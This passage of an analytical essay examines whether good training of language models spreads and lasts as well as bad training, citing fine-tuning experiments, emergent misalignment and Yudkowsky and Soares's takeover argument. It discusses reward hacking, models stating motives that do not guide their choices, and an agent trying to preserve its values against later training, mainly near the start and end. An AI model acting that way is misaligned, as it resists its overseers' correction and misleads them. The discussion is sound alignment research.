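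The averaged formula helps to separate the two points. The commenter's point concerns p · (1 − p) · G, which combines how unsettled a choice is with how much reward depends on it. This product can be large for a prohibition and small for a wish. Turner's remaining point seems to concern d(s), the share of time the agent spends in each situation. An agent that wants to help people goes where it can help them and so gets more training in helping, while an agent that avoids a place gets no training there. Seeking out situations in this way would also strengthen a desire for approval in an agent whose users reward it for pleasing them.

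The recent experiments suggest that prohibitions are less limited than Turner feared, though they don't compare a wish to help with a rule against harm. Del Pinal and colleagues trained mainly on refusals, which carried over to other subjects. In many of the good stories in the pretraining experiment, an AI considers a bad action and decides against it. Neither result shows what would happen if the model had a strong motive to get around its rules.

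### How long good training lasts

Good training would protect an agent's values only if its effects survived later bad training. Rao and colleagues found that a model first trained on safe financial advice still became misaligned when risky advice followed. Repairing a model also did not make it resistant to later risky training when the safe and risky answers had similar lengths. Tice and colleagues found that their good stories did not make models less prone to emergent misalignment, although the stories' benefits did survive harmless fine-tuning.

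The storeroom example suggests a reason. The second stretch of good practice, 350 rewarded tasks, lowered the probability of the shortcut there from 2 to 0.2 percent. Training the agent on just two supplied examples of the shortcut would undo that stretch, because the agent would find the shortcut so unlikely that each example would change it a lot. If a faulty scoring rule instead rewarded shortcuts the agent took by itself, undoing the stretch would take about 350 attempts, since the agent would hardly ever take one. Good practice therefore gives little protection against supplied examples but a good deal against learning from one's own behaviour. Both null results come from supplied examples, which is the harder test. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for its own wrong answers, earlier safety training did reduce the damage.

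How a model learns good conduct may also matter. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) proposes that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that a few steps of fine-tuning can bring one of them out without fixing it firmly. It also proposes that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits may entrench that character more deeply. The paper describes its evidence as early.

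On present evidence, good training spreads about as widely as bad training in language models, and sometimes more widely. Bad training doesn't always spread either, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to it. The evidence that good training lasts longer is much weaker. In the fine-tuning experiments, a short run of supplied examples could push a model either way, and its earlier training gave it little protection.

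### Whether the goodness goes deep enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. In an online supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they accept emergent misalignment as evidence that training a model to behave well in one respect might make it behave well in others. They call this a positive update, "albeit a minor one", because they now expect weak AI systems to be more useful than they had thought.

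They doubt that it would help with a superintelligence. The direction inside a model that looks like goodness might only correlate with goodness. For example, it might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. A very capable system that pushed hard in that direction would probably produce a bad result.

They also argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without being motivated by it. Light training can make today's models profess virtue or vice, and a model may give sound ethical advice in one conversation and act against it in another. They think the important factor is whatever selects the role the model plays, which could change as the system becomes more capable.

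Whether an agent's values are truly good makes little difference to its attempt to keep them. The argument about roles is more serious, and several results support it. The models that Dubiński and colleagues repaired behaved well until an instruction resembled their bad training, and GLM-4.5-Air kept stating motives that did not guide its choices.

Evans's current guess, by contrast, is that most sophisticated behaviour in today's models comes through the characters they play, not from a hidden and alien agent underneath, according to Qureshi. He allows that reward hacking may be a sign of some motive that isn't fully part of the assistant character. If he is right, strengthening a good character would strengthen most of what drives the model.

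This view could support the stronger claim that good conduct generalizes better than other skills. A model that learns one kind of arithmetic need not get better at another, but a model that takes on an honest character also answers questions it wasn't trained on as that character would. Del Pinal and colleagues' results fit this idea. But they compared ethical theories with one another, not good conduct with other skills, and they judged each model's outlook by what it said it would endorse.

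Evans also sees a practical difference between good and bad spread, even if they are equally strong. Misalignment can take many forms, all of them bad, whereas developers want one particular form of good conduct with almost no exceptions. If a billion people use a model each month, a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misbehaviour will affect a great many of them. He therefore expects training good conduct to remain complicated.

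An agent protecting its values has the same difficulty, because only one set of values is its own. If good training works mainly by bringing out characters already common in human writing, that training may keep the agent decent while replacing its values with more ordinary ones.
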